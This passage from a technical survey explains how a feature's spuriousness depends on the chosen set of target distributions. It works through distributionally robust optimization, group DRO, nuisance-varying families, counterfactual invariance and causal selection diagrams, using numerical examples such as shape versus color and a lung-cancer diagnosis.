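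- It becomes harmful when it triggers the class by itself, with no object of that class in the picture.

In a study by Neuhaus and colleagues, a machine-learning researcher spent about 13 hours inspecting ten patterns that a classifier had learned for each ImageNet class, using a synthesized image, five training photographs and maps of where each pattern was active. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then found real photographs that contained a spurious feature without the class object, and several ImageNet classifiers labeled empty bird feeders as hummingbirds. They note that such a feature need not lower accuracy on the ordinary test set. The photographs of empty feeders are in effect an additional target distribution, and the feature is harmful because classifiers mislabel them. *Spawrious* (2023) adopts this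 definition of harm but tests for it on a different distribution, in which the training correlations between backgrounds and classes are reversed.

Neuhaus and colleagues also point out that people use context to identify objects, so they may rely on a cue that isn't part of the object. Bell and Wang add that human vision varies between cultures, and that developers of medical systems often want to outperform doctors. Such a system might succeed because it uses a cue that no doctor uses.

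### Five features that divide the definitions

In the shape-and-color example with $p$ between 0.8 and 0.95, color does not cause the label, since recoloring a digit would not change its label. Color correlates with the label, but a person asked to read the digit would ignore it. Color is therefore spurious by the causal, single-feature, sufficiency and human-likeness definitions, and also by comparison with an ideal distribution at $p = 0.5$. It is not spurious relative to this range of target distributions, and removing it would raise the lowest achievable worst-case log loss from 0.415 to 0.562.

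Moonlight is a natural example of the same issue. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, but changing the tide would not change the light. The association is therefore spurious in the statistical sense, though Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict tides fairly well from it. The test in *The Trap of Trajectory* would presumably give the same result, since the association should disappear once the phase is held fixed. That result matters to a developer mainly if the phase is available as an input, because brightness then adds nothing. If nobody has recorded the phase, brightness is a useful proxy, meaning a feature that does not cause the label but carries information about an unobserved cause of it. Relative to a target set of dark coastlines, brightness isn't spurious. Adding brightly lit harbors to the set could make it spurious, even though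 the causes of the tides would be the same.

A cause of the label can be spurious relative to a set of target distributions if its effect varies across the set. Eisenstein regards this as a more extreme kind of shift, in which the meaning of the feature changes. Suppose a drug dose with mean 0 and variance 1 raises a recovery score by 1 per unit at the training hospital but lowers it by 0.5 per unit at another, where many patients have a condition that makes the drug harmful. A predictor trained at the first hospital has an avoidable squared error of $(1+0.5)^2 = 2.25$ at the second. A predictor that ignores the dose has an avoidable error of 1 at the first hospital and 0.25 at the second. The dose is therefore spurious under the reliance version, even though it affects recovery at both hospitals. The minimax predictor still gives it a weight of 0.25, so it is not spurious under the exclusion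 version. If the hospitals recorded the condition, a predictor could combine it with the dose and might not have to drop either.

Some correlations are stable but unacceptable to rely on. Bell and Wang describe filters for abusive posts. Minority groups receive so much online abuse that mentions of them predict it, but a filter that relies on these mentions will also block innocent posts. If the target set contains only whole platforms, and risk is the average error on each, the mentions may not be spurious. The developer can add the distribution of posts that members of a group write about themselves, where abuse is presumably much rarer. Relying on the mentions may then raise the worst-case risk. The addition is legitimate because the filter will process such posts.

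That remedy doesn't work for every harm. If a user asks an image generator for "a CEO" and it produces mostly men, its output matches the current heads of large American companies, who are mostly men. A developer could add an imaginary distribution with equal numbers of men and women, but this would treat a decision about what the model should depict as if it were a forecast about deployment. It is clearer to call the correlation between CEOs and men unacceptable and restrict its use, whether or not it is spurious.

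Finally, a feature can harm one network and leave another unaffected. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) describe a task of sorting digits into even and odd. In training, a white patch appears at the bottom left of even digits and the bottom right of odd ones; in testing, its position is random. A fully connected network learns the patch's position and fails in testing. A Deep Sets network cannot use the position, because it processes pieces of the image separately and combines them without regard to where they were. In a related experiment, they stacked two pictures and made the upper one a misleading cue that matched the label perfectly in training. When the cue was harder to learn than the lower picture, a standard image network classified coats and dresses with 98.95% accuracy with the cue blanked out. With an easier cue, its accuracy was 50.75%, about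 chance.

Murali and colleagues conclude that distribution shift alone can't separate harmful spurious features from benign ones. This criticism also applies to the set-relative definition. If the digits are legible, the patch isn't needed for perfect training accuracy, so it fails the preliminary condition that a feature must help in training. The definition then doesn't classify the patch as spurious or benign, even though one of the networks fails. A developer can repair the reliance version by replacing $f_P$, the optimal predictor, with the predictor a particular network learns, and dropping the preliminary condition. The patch is then spurious for the fully connected network but not for Deep Sets. The exclusion version can't be repaired this way because it doesn't refer to a trained model.

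### The objection that every feature is spurious for some set

A critic could object that a relative definition makes it too easy to call a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang provide a basis for this objection when they argue that all correlations would be spurious if they had to hold in every possible distribution. They draw an analogy with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no method is best on all problems.

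In a two-label problem scored by accuracy, a critic and a developer can reach opposite verdicts on whether a useful feature is spurious by choosing different sets of target distributions. Suppose the feature helps on the training distribution $P$. Let $D$ have the same inputs as $P$, but let every label be the opposite of the trained predictor's answer. The trained predictor is always wrong on $D$, while a predictor that gives every input the same label uses no features and is right some of the time on both $P$ and $D$. The feature is therefore spurious on the reliance version, relative to the set containing $P$ and $D$. If the set contains only $P$, no feature that helps in training is spurious.

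A claim that a feature is spurious relative to a stated set of target distributions is substantive because it can be false. Every bridge would collapse under some load, but it is still useful to know whether a particular bridge can carry a 40-ton truck. Color is harmful at some values of $p$, but it is not spurious relative to the range 0.8 to 0.95. The rival definitions have similar difficulties. Gardner and colleagues count every informative word as spurious, Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition may cover every feature, and the relevance definition can label the same feature spurious for one task and not for another. Even the causal definition requires assumptions about a wider system.

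This reply only partly answers the objection. The assumptions in a causal model are true or false regardless of the developer's plans, whereas a target set partly reflects those plans. Two developers who choose different sets can reach opposite verdicts on a feature without contradicting each other, and the definition provides no way to tell which of them chose well. It also doesn't explain why a feature fails. Causal knowledge can help with both problems. Eisenstein cites the principle that shifts tend to alter only a few parts of a causal system, and in language, word frequencies change more readily than word meanings. This gives a developer a reason to include distributions where reviewers dislike pizza before ones where "amazing" is negative. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge.

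### Disputes about words and disputes about design

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when the two sides agree on the relevant facts and disagree only about the language used to describe them. One test is to ban the disputed word and see whether a disagreement remains. None remains in the moonlight example, because the statistician and the tide forecaster agree that the light does not move the sea and that it helps predict the tide.

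Another dispute that is mostly about terminology concerns perfect correlations. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and can occur with several labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that an attribute can match the label perfectly in the data and still be spurious. On either view, it would be a mistake for a classifier to rely on a photographer's signature, however often it matched the label.

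The dispute over "amazing" is partly about terminology and partly about how to design training data. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful for classifying real film reviews, but they want to control for it when testing whether a machine understands language. Schwartz and Stanovsky oppose balancing training data to remove all such correlations, because a model needs default assumptions when context is missing. Someone who hears that a friend received a gift reasonably assumes that the friend is happy, though this is not always true. Removing that association from the training data produces a different model from keeping it and teaching the exceptions.

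The distinction that Joshi and colleagues draw also affects model design. A model can safely ignore a director's name, but it has to combine "not" with the words around it. When Joshi and colleagues removed necessary features from a model's internal representation, performance fell significantly. Such features are also harder to test. One language model was tested on sentence pairs that shared most of their words but where the second sentence did not follow from the first. It classified 93.6% of them correctly when they came from the dataset it was trained on, but only 56.2% of similar pairs from a separate challenge set. Joshi and colleagues caution that the lower score could also reflect constructions that the challenge set requires but that were rare in training, such as the passive voice. A developer who blamed the shared words alone might remove a useful cue instead of adding more varied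 training sentences.

People can agree on the deployment conditions for a waterbird classifier and still disagree about whether the background is a spurious feature. If a survey team photographs birds only in their usual habitats, using the background could make the classifier more accurate. Someone who wants the classifier to recognize the bird itself would give up that accuracy, and no fact about the survey sites would show that this preference was mistaken.

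## Ways to describe the set, and what each makes spurious

A developer who knows where a classifier will be used still has to specify the set of target distributions. Listing them all is rarely possible, so researchers describe the set with a rule that fixes part of the joint distribution and lets the rest vary. Four kinds of rule are common, and a feature can be spurious under one but not another.

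### All distributions near the training distribution

The most general rules come from distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes worst-case risk over a stated set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to a 1958 study of how many newspapers a vendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set defined by these alone always includes implausible ones. Later researchers instead used every distribution within a chosen radius of a reference distribution, usually the training data. The developer sets the radius and can shrink it until only the reference remains. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives divergence balls and Wasserstein balls as canonical examples of such sets.

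A divergence ball of radius $\delta$ is the set

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{D : \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\phi(r)\big] \le \delta\Big\}, \qquad r(x,y) = \frac{D(x,y)}{P(x,y)}$$

The choice $\phi(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\phi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the $\chi^2$ divergence. The ratio $r$ is a weight on each example, so the ball contains reweighted versions of the training distribution. Reweighting can change the label frequencies, the mix of inputs and the relation between inputs and labels. For these two divergences, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that the ball excludes any distribution containing examples that have probability zero under $P$. For example, if $P$ has no cows on sand, neither does any distribution in the ball. Similarly, if a photographer's signature appears only on waterbird pictures in $P$,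 it perfectly predicts a waterbird under every distribution in the ball, whatever the radius.

One might expect the minimax classifier for such a ball to be more cautious than the ordinary one. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that, when the metric is accuracy, it is the same classifier. The $\chi^2$ case shows why. Suppose a classifier has error rate $e$ on $P$. The worst reweighting adds weight to the examples it gets wrong and removes weight from the rest, which raises the error rate to

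$$e + \sqrt{\delta\, e(1-e)}$$

or to 1 if the radius is large enough. Below 1, this quantity increases with $e$ and does not depend on which examples the classifier gets wrong. The classifier with the lowest training error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and a feature that the training-optimal classifier needs stays in use. Hu and colleagues also proved a version for common training losses, including log loss. If the predictor can take any form and the developer knows $P$ exactly, some minimax predictor makes the same decisions as the training-optimal classifier, though its confidence may differ.

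A Wasserstein ball allows examples to move, at a cost that depends on how far they go. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average movement that would turn one into the other:

$$W(D,P) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(\xi,\xi')\sim\gamma}\,[d(\xi,\xi')]$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing examples from $D$ with examples from $P$, and $d$ is the distance between the two examples in a pair. The ball can include distributions with inputs that never occur in training. At radius zero, the method reduces to ordinary averaging over the training data, and at a large enough radius, the ball contains every distribution concentrated on a single example (*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, 2018).

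Kuhn and colleagues note that many popular regularizers, which are penalties added to the training loss, amount to robustness of this kind. For a linear predictor with weights $w_j$ trained by log loss, suppose that labels stay fixed, that features can take any numerical value, and that $d$ is the largest change in any single feature. The worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is then

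$$R_P(w) + \varepsilon \sum_j |w_j|$$

A penalty on absolute weights sets some of them to exactly zero, so this minimax predictor drops features that reduce the training loss too little to offset the penalty, even if their relation to the label never changes. In the shape-and-color example with $p = 0.9$ in training, shape's weight reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and color's at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. Between those radii the minimax linear predictor uses only color, so shape is spurious under the exclusion version and color is not. The result also depends on units. Recording a length in millimeters instead of meters makes the same physical change a thousand times larger numerically, which can change whether the predictor keeps the length.

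### All mixtures of named groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, object that a divergence ball can lead to pessimistic models designed for implausible distributions. In group DRO, the developer divides the training data into $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and the target set contains every mixture of them:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g} q_g = 1\Big\}$$

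The proportions $q_g$ can take any values, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Putting all the weight on the group with the highest risk attains that maximum, so

$$R_{\mathcal{Q}}(f) = \max_{g}\; R_{P_g}(f)$$

The developer can therefore find the worst case among infinitely many mixtures by comparing $m$ numbers.

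The usual choice, used in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), is one group for each combination of label and suspect attribute. The Waterbirds benchmark has four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues built it by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land.

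In the shape-and-color example, a classifier that follows color is always wrong in the two groups where color and label disagree, while one that follows shape is wrong 25% of the time in every group. Color is also unused under log loss, because an equal mixture of the four groups is the domain with $p = 0.5$.

This result holds even if the developer expects $p$ never to fall below 0.8, because the set includes distributions made up entirely of one mismatched group. If the groups are instead two whole domains with $p = 0.8$ and $p = 0.95$, their mixtures only cover values of $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95, so color is worth using. An attribute that wasn't used to define the groups keeps its relation to the label within each group, so group DRO doesn't protect against a change in that relation.

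Hu and colleagues propose a set between these two designs, where only the group proportions change and they stay within a divergence ball. For the $\chi^2$ divergence and a small radius, the worst-case risk is

$$R_P(f) + \sqrt{\delta}\,\cdot\,(\text{standard deviation of the group risks})$$

where each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data. The earlier formula for the unrestricted ball has the same form, since $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ is the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 error across individual examples. Using group risks makes it matter where the errors fall. A classifier whose errors are concentrated in one small group has a higher worst-case risk than one with the same number of errors spread evenly.

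Hu and colleagues used linear models to compare ordinary training, training on an unrestricted KL ball, and training on the grouped set. On the Adult dataset, with the labels as groups, the first two methods had nearly the same error rates on the original distribution, 15.3% and 15.4%. When the label proportions shifted in the worst permitted way, both had an error rate of 30.4%. Training on the grouped set gave error rates of 18.7% on the original distribution and 19.1% under the worst shift.

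In practice, a correct description of the set is not enough to obtain its minimax predictor when a large neural network can fit every training example. A network with almost no loss on any example also has almost no loss on any group, so all such networks score almost equally well on the average and worst-group objectives. Sagawa and colleagues observed this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to identify blond hair and the groups combined hair color with gender. With standard settings, networks trained by ERM and by group DRO both classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly on test data. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented perfect fitting, the figures were 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that low training loss on a minority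 group does not guarantee high test accuracy there.

### Families that vary one link

Group DRO needs enough examples of every combination of label and attribute. When the attribute is as detailed as the whole background of a picture, most groups would contain one example at most. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* describes the set through a nuisance $z$, a variable whose relation to the label may change. Every distribution in this "nuisance-varying family" has the form

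$$D(x,y,z) = P(y)\; D(z\mid y)\; P(x\mid y,z)$$

Only the middle factor, the distribution of the nuisance given the label, varies across domains. Label frequencies stay fixed, and so does the distribution of inputs given the label and nuisance. A cow on grass looks the same in every domain, but the share of cows that are on grass can change. The shape-and-color example is a small case of this, with color as the nuisance and $p$ as the strength of its link to the label.

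When part of the input reflects only the nuisance, as color does, the minimax predictor drops it if the link can vary enough. Other inputs mix label and nuisance. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* gives an example with a numerical label $y$ of mean 0 and variance 1:

- The nuisance $z$ is $a y$ plus noise of variance 0.5, where $a$ depends on the domain.
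- The input $x_1$ is $y - z$ plus noise of variance 1.5.
- The input $x_2$ is $y + z$ plus noise of variance 0.5.

The covariance of $x_1$ with the label is $1-a$ and that of $x_2$ is $1+a$, so either can be positive, zero or negative. The optimal predictor for $a = 1$ does worse at $a = -1$, measured by log loss, than a prediction that ignores both inputs. Yet in the sum $x_1 + x_2$ the nuisance cancels, leaving $2y$ plus noise. A linear predictor $u x_1 + v x_2$ has the error

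$$y - u x_1 - v x_2 = (1-u-v)\,y + (u-v)\,z - \text{noise}$$

If $a$ can be any number, the worst-case squared error is infinite unless $u = v$. The best weights are $u = v = 1/3$, which give a squared error of 1/3 in every domain, compared with 1 for ignoring the inputs. Neither input is a stable feature, but the minimax linear predictor uses both. A developer who tested the inputs one at a time and deleted the unstable ones would lose all the available information.

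Veitch and colleagues arrive at a similar set by starting from tests that alter an input. A tester might change "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" and check whether a model's estimate of the review's helpfulness changes. Let $X(z)$ be the input that would have occurred if the attribute $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor "counterfactually invariant" to $Z$ if

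$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Such a predictor can depend only on the part of the input that $Z$ does not influence, written $X_Z^{\perp}$. $Z$ influences the rest of the input, which has two parts. One has no causal link to the label, such as a positive adjective that doesn't make a review more helpful. The other is causally linked to the label, such as the extra detail that enthusiastic reviewers supply.

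They call the association between $Y$ and $Z$ "purely spurious" when

$$Y \perp X \mid X_Z^{\perp},\, Z$$

This means that, given the attribute and the part of the input it doesn't influence, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Shape and color satisfy the condition because color is the attribute, shape is the part it doesn't influence, and the input contains nothing else.

In the purely spurious case, Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor is minimax for squared error or log loss. They take any predictor that benefits from using the attribute in one domain and construct another domain where the link is reversed, so that using the attribute hurts. This requires every value of the attribute to occur with more than one label. When the label produces the input, as when a film's rating shapes the text of a review, no further causal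 assumption is needed. When the input produces the label, the association must come from either a hidden common cause or the way the data were selected, but not both, and the effects of a common cause and the input on the label must be additive.

The theorem also requires the target set to include every possible link between $Y$ and $Z$. For shape and color, the set must include every $p$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ stays between 0.6 and 0.95, a predictor that uses only shape is still counterfactually invariant, but it is not minimax under log loss.

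When the association is not purely spurious, invariance can discard useful information, as it does with the detailed reviews. In a smaller example from Veitch and colleagues, the label $Y$ and $Z$ are each 0 or 1, and the input is 1 only when both are 1. Changing $Z$ can change the input, so an invariant predictor must ignore the input and always make the same prediction. But whenever the input is 1, the label is also 1, however $Y$ and $Z$ are related. Suppose half the labels are 1 and, in every domain, at least half of those examples have $Z = 1$. The best invariant predictor has a log loss of 0.693. A predictor that gives label 1 a probability of 1 when the input is 1, and one third otherwise, never has a log loss above 0.477.

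The paper on nuisance-varying families proposes a weaker requirement that avoids some of this loss. A summary $r(x)$ of the input must leave the nuisance with no further information about the label, under a distribution where label and nuisance are independent. The optimal predictor based on such a summary does at least as well in every domain of the family as a predictor that ignores the input. All counterfactually invariant summaries meet this requirement, but in some families the best summary that meets it depends on the nuisance and outperforms every invariant one.

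Counterfactual invariance is also hard to verify, because nobody observes the same review written with a different sentiment. Veitch and colleagues derive consequences of it that can be tested on ordinary data. For instance, if the label produces the input, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of $Z$ among examples with the same label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows that a predictor can pass this independence test and still be far from invariant.

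### Causal diagrams with marked mechanisms

A nuisance-varying family frees a single link. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, describe sets where any chosen part of the data-generating process may change. They begin with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per variable, giving its distribution for each setting of its direct causes, or parents. A selection diagram adds a mark, drawn as a square node $S$ with an arrow into a variable, wherever the process that generates the variable may differ between domains. If $M$ is the set of marked variables, the target set contains every distribution of the form

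$$D = \prod_{V\in M} D(V\mid \text{parents of } V)\;\prod_{V\notin M} P(V\mid \text{parents of } V)$$

The marked factors can change arbitrarily, while the unmarked ones stay as they were in training. (Anchor regression and related methods limit the size of the changes instead.) Subbaswamy and colleagues call a predictor stable if it does not depend on the marks. For a predictor that estimates the probability of a target $T$ from a set of features $\mathbf{Z}$, this means

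$$P(T\mid \mathbf{Z}) = P(T\mid \mathbf{Z}, S)$$

Their example is a tool for diagnosing lung cancer from two recorded facts, whether a patient has chest pain and whether the patient takes aspirin. Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the hospital does not record, raises the risk of cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Illustrative numbers make the consequences visible:

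- Half the patients smoke. Cancer is present in 30% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers, so 20% of all patients have it.
- The training hospital gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 20% of nonsmokers.
- With cancer, 80% of patients have pain without aspirin and 60% with it. Without cancer, the figures are 20% and 10%.

For a patient who has pain despite taking aspirin, the training-optimal predictor gives a 68% probability of cancer. Aspirin contributes to this estimate because it makes the pain more significant and suggests that the patient smokes.

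In the first case, the mark is on aspirin, because prescribing policies differ between hospitals. If another hospital gives aspirin to 20% of smokers and 80% of nonsmokers, the true probability for this patient is 49%, so the 68% estimate is 19 points too high. Using either feature alone is also unstable, because aspirin's relation to smoking varies and the amount of pain in a hospital depends on how much aspirin its doctors prescribe. The only stable choice is to use neither feature and predict the base rate of 20% for every patient.

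Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this by treating aspirin as if someone had assigned it, which removes its connection to smoking but keeps its effect on pain. In causal notation, $do(A)$ stands for such an assignment, and

$$P(T\mid C, do(A)) \;\propto\; P(T)\,P(C\mid T,A)$$

where $C$ is pain and $A$ is aspirin. For the same patient this gives $0.2\times0.6 = 0.12$ for cancer and $0.8\times0.1 = 0.08$ for no cancer, hence a probability of 60%. They call this predictor the surgery estimator, because assigning a variable amounts to cutting the arrows into it.

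If the mark is on pain instead of aspirin, perhaps because hospitals ask about pain differently, the prescribing policy is fixed. The stable predictor can then use aspirin as a clue to smoking, but it must drop pain. The probability of cancer is 26% for patients on aspirin and 14% for the others. If the mark is on cancer, the frequency of cancer and its relation to smoking may both change. The stable predictor then uses only how pain depends on cancer and aspirin, which is equivalent to starting from even odds of cancer.

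| Marked mechanism | What the stable predictor uses | Probability of cancer for a patient with pain despite aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Base rate, pain, and aspirin both as context for pain and as a clue to smoking | 68% |
| Aspirin | Base rate, pain, and aspirin as context for pain | 60% |
| Pain | Base rate, and aspirin as a clue to smoking | 26% |
| Cancer | Pain, and aspirin as context for pain | 86% |

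The training data and the arrows between the medical variables are the same in every row, so someone who knows the hospitals has to decide where the marks go.

A stable predictor is not always minimax. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the surgery estimator is minimax for squared error if it reduces to an ordinary prediction from a subset of the features, as it does when pain is marked, or if it does not depend on any marked variable. Neither condition holds when aspirin is marked, and in that case they show only that the estimator is the best of the stable predictors.

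Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, arrange stable predictors in three levels, according to how precisely each can remove an unstable arrow:

- **Conditioning** selects a subset of recorded features. This is the least precise option, and in the aspirin example it removed everything.
- **Intervening** treats a variable as assigned, which cuts all the arrows into it, including any stable ones.
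- **Counterfactuals** can cut a single arrow. In the aspirin example, one could replace recorded pain with the pain the patient would have had without aspirin.

Each level includes the predictors from the previous level, but the more precise levels require more assumptions. A developer can always learn a conditional prediction from training data. Hidden variables can make it impossible to compute an interventional prediction from that data, and counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations, such as linearity.

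The choice of which variables to record matters as much as the marks. The same paper discusses a model trained on hospital patients with pneumonia, which learned that those with asthma were less likely to die, because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, before anyone had received that care, so its low risk estimates for asthma patients were dangerous. If the data had included intensive-care status, a prediction based on asthma, pneumonia and that status would have been stable under changes in admission policy, and asthma would have been safe to use.

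Diagrams also show that an effect of the label can be safer than its causes. In a simulation by Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, ten binary causes determine the label except when a hidden factor flips it, which happens 20% of the time. A feature $W$ records the hidden factor, with an error rate that is marked as variable. Another feature $Z$ copies the label 90% of the time and copies $W$ otherwise, and its mechanism carries no mark. They compared three classifiers:

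| Classifier uses | Error in first training domain | Error in second training domain | Error in target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that copies $Z$ isn't strictly stable, because $Z$ sometimes copies $W$. But its error can't exceed 10%, however unreliable $W$ becomes, so it has a lower worst-case risk than the classifier that uses only the causes. A method that removes every unstable dependence would rule out this classifier. Jalaldoust and colleagues instead calculate the highest risk a predictor could have, given the training data and the marks, and search for the predictor that minimizes it.

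### Opposite verdicts on color

Return to the classifier trained at $p = 0.9$ and judged by accuracy, and suppose that $p$ could fall to 0.6 in deployment. The $\chi^2$ divergence between that domain and the training distribution is

$$0.9\left(\frac{0.6}{0.9}-1\right)^2 + 0.1\left(\frac{0.4}{0.1}-1\right)^2 = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1$$

The developer could describe the target set as the nuisance-varying family with $p$ between 0.6 and 0.95, or as the $\chi^2$ ball of radius 1, which contains the whole family.

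| Target set | Worst accuracy, following color | Worst accuracy, following shape |
|---|---|---|
| Family with $p$ from 0.6 to 0.95 | 60% | 75% |
| $\chi^2$ ball of radius 1 | 60% | 32% |

Among classifiers that give one definite answer to each input, the minimax classifier follows shape in the family and color in the ball. Color is therefore spurious relative to the family but not the ball, under both the reliance and the exclusion versions. Color has the same worst case in both sets, so the difference comes from shape, which is right 75% of the time throughout the family but only 32% of the time under one distribution in the ball.

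A developer who expects people to keep writing digits the same way can rule that distribution out and use the family. But if a new scanner might blur the digits, shape could also become less reliable, and the family would leave out a shift that matters.

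## How a feature's weight changes as the allowed shift grows

When a developer scores a classifier by accuracy, color is either worth using or not. Under log loss, the minimax weight on color fell from 2.20 to zero as the range of $p$ widened. A small regression model shows how the size of the allowed shift determines where a feature's weight falls between full use and none.

In the model, which comes from Zuo and Wang, a label has two causes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, but the developer records only $C_2$. The label is the sum of the two causes and some noise:

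$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y$$

A third variable, $X$, is a proxy for the missing cause, as a laboratory measurement might be for a patient's underlying condition. It rises with the first cause and falls with the second:

$$X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor that uses $C_2$ alone is $C_2$ itself. Its error is $C_1 + \varepsilon_Y$, so its mean squared error is 2.

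Adding $X$ helps because $X + C_2 = C_1 + \varepsilon_X$, a noisy reading of the missing cause. A predictor that gives this reading a weight $b$ predicts $C_2 + b(X + C_2)$, and its error is

$$(1-b)\,C_1 + \varepsilon_Y - b\,\varepsilon_X$$

The mean squared error is therefore $1 + (1-b)^2 + b^2$, which is lowest at $b = 1/2$, where it equals 1.5.

### A proxy that becomes noisier

Suppose that after deployment $X$ picks up extra noise of variance $d^2$, perhaps because the laboratory buys a less precise instrument. The risk becomes

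$$R_d(b) = 1 + (1-b)^2 + b^2(1+d^2)$$

For the trained predictor, with $b = 1/2$, this is $1.5 + 0.25\,d^2$. It passes 2 at $d = 1.41$, and beyond that point the developer would have done better to leave $X$ out.

The developer could also have given $X$ less weight. Let the target set contain every $d$ up to a limit $D$. Extra noise hurts any predictor that uses $X$, so the worst domain is always $d = D$. Minimizing the risk there gives

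$$b_D = \frac{1}{2+D^2}, \qquad \text{worst-case risk} = 1 + \frac{1+D^2}{2+D^2}$$

As in the color example, this predictor is minimax because it is optimal in its worst domain. If the variables are Gaussian, no nonlinear predictor does better.

| Largest allowed shift $D$ | Minimax weight on $X$ | Worst-case error, trained predictor | Worst-case error, minimax predictor | Minimax predictor's error if nothing shifts |
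|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 1.67 | 1.56 |
| 1.41 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 2.50 | 1.83 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.50 | 1.94 | 1.90 |

At $D = 4$ the minimax predictor's worst-case error is 1.94, against 5.5 for the trained predictor. Using $C_2$ alone gives 2, so most of the benefit of $X$ is gone by this point. If no shift occurs, the minimax predictor's error is 1.90, higher than the trained predictor's 1.5.

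Under the reliance version of the definition, $X$ is spurious once $D$ exceeds 1.41. Under the exclusion version, it is not spurious for any finite $D$, because the minimax weight approaches zero without reaching it.

### Why the weight does not reach zero

The worst-case risk here is the training risk plus $D^2b^2$. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) note in *Anchor regression* that, in general, guarding against independent measurement noise of limited variance amounts to adding a ridge penalty, which depends on the squares of the weights. A squared penalty is very small for weights near zero. At $D = 4$, raising the weight on $X$ from 0 to 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.0016 but lowers the training risk by about 0.02. The penalty for a Wasserstein ball in the previous section depended on the absolute values of the weights instead, so it could push a weight to exactly zero.

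Added noise reduces the information $X$ carries about $C_1$ but never removes all of it. The weight can reach zero if the dependence of $X$ on $C_1$ can weaken. Let $X = a\,C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$, where $a$ can take any value from $a_0 \ge 0$ to 1. The minimax weight is then $a_0/(1+a_0^2)$. When $a_0 = 0$, the set includes a domain where $X$ carries no information about the missing cause, just as color carries none at $p = 0.5$, so the minimax predictor drops $X$.

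Some shifts make the proxy more valuable. Zuo and Wang show that a change in the mean of $C_1$ always favors keeping $X$, because $X$ is the only recorded variable that reflects the change. If that mean can move by up to $m$ in either direction, while $X$ can also gain noise up to $D$, the minimax weight for a linear predictor is

$$b = \frac{1+m^2}{2+m^2+D^2}$$

With $m = 4$ and $D = 0$, the weight rises to 0.94. With $m = D$, it stays at 1/2, the ordinary training value, however large the two shifts are. So a developer who knows only that large shifts are possible can't tell whether to raise or lower the weight on $X$.

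Whether the weight changes gradually also depends on the loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with loss $|1 - xz|$, where $z$ is the input and the developer chooses a weight $x$ between 0 and 1. In training, $z$ is always 1, so the best weight is 1. Over a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$, the worst-case loss is $1 - x + rx$. The minimax weight stays at 1 while $r$ is below 1 and jumps to 0 when $r$ passes 1.

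### Anchor regression

In the proxy calculation, the kind of shift was known. Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, learns the possible directions of shift from differences between training domains, and the developer chooses how large a shift to allow. The method requires an anchor, which is a variable, such as the hospital a record came from, that originates outside the system and accounts for some of the variation in the training data. The predictor doesn't need the anchor after deployment.

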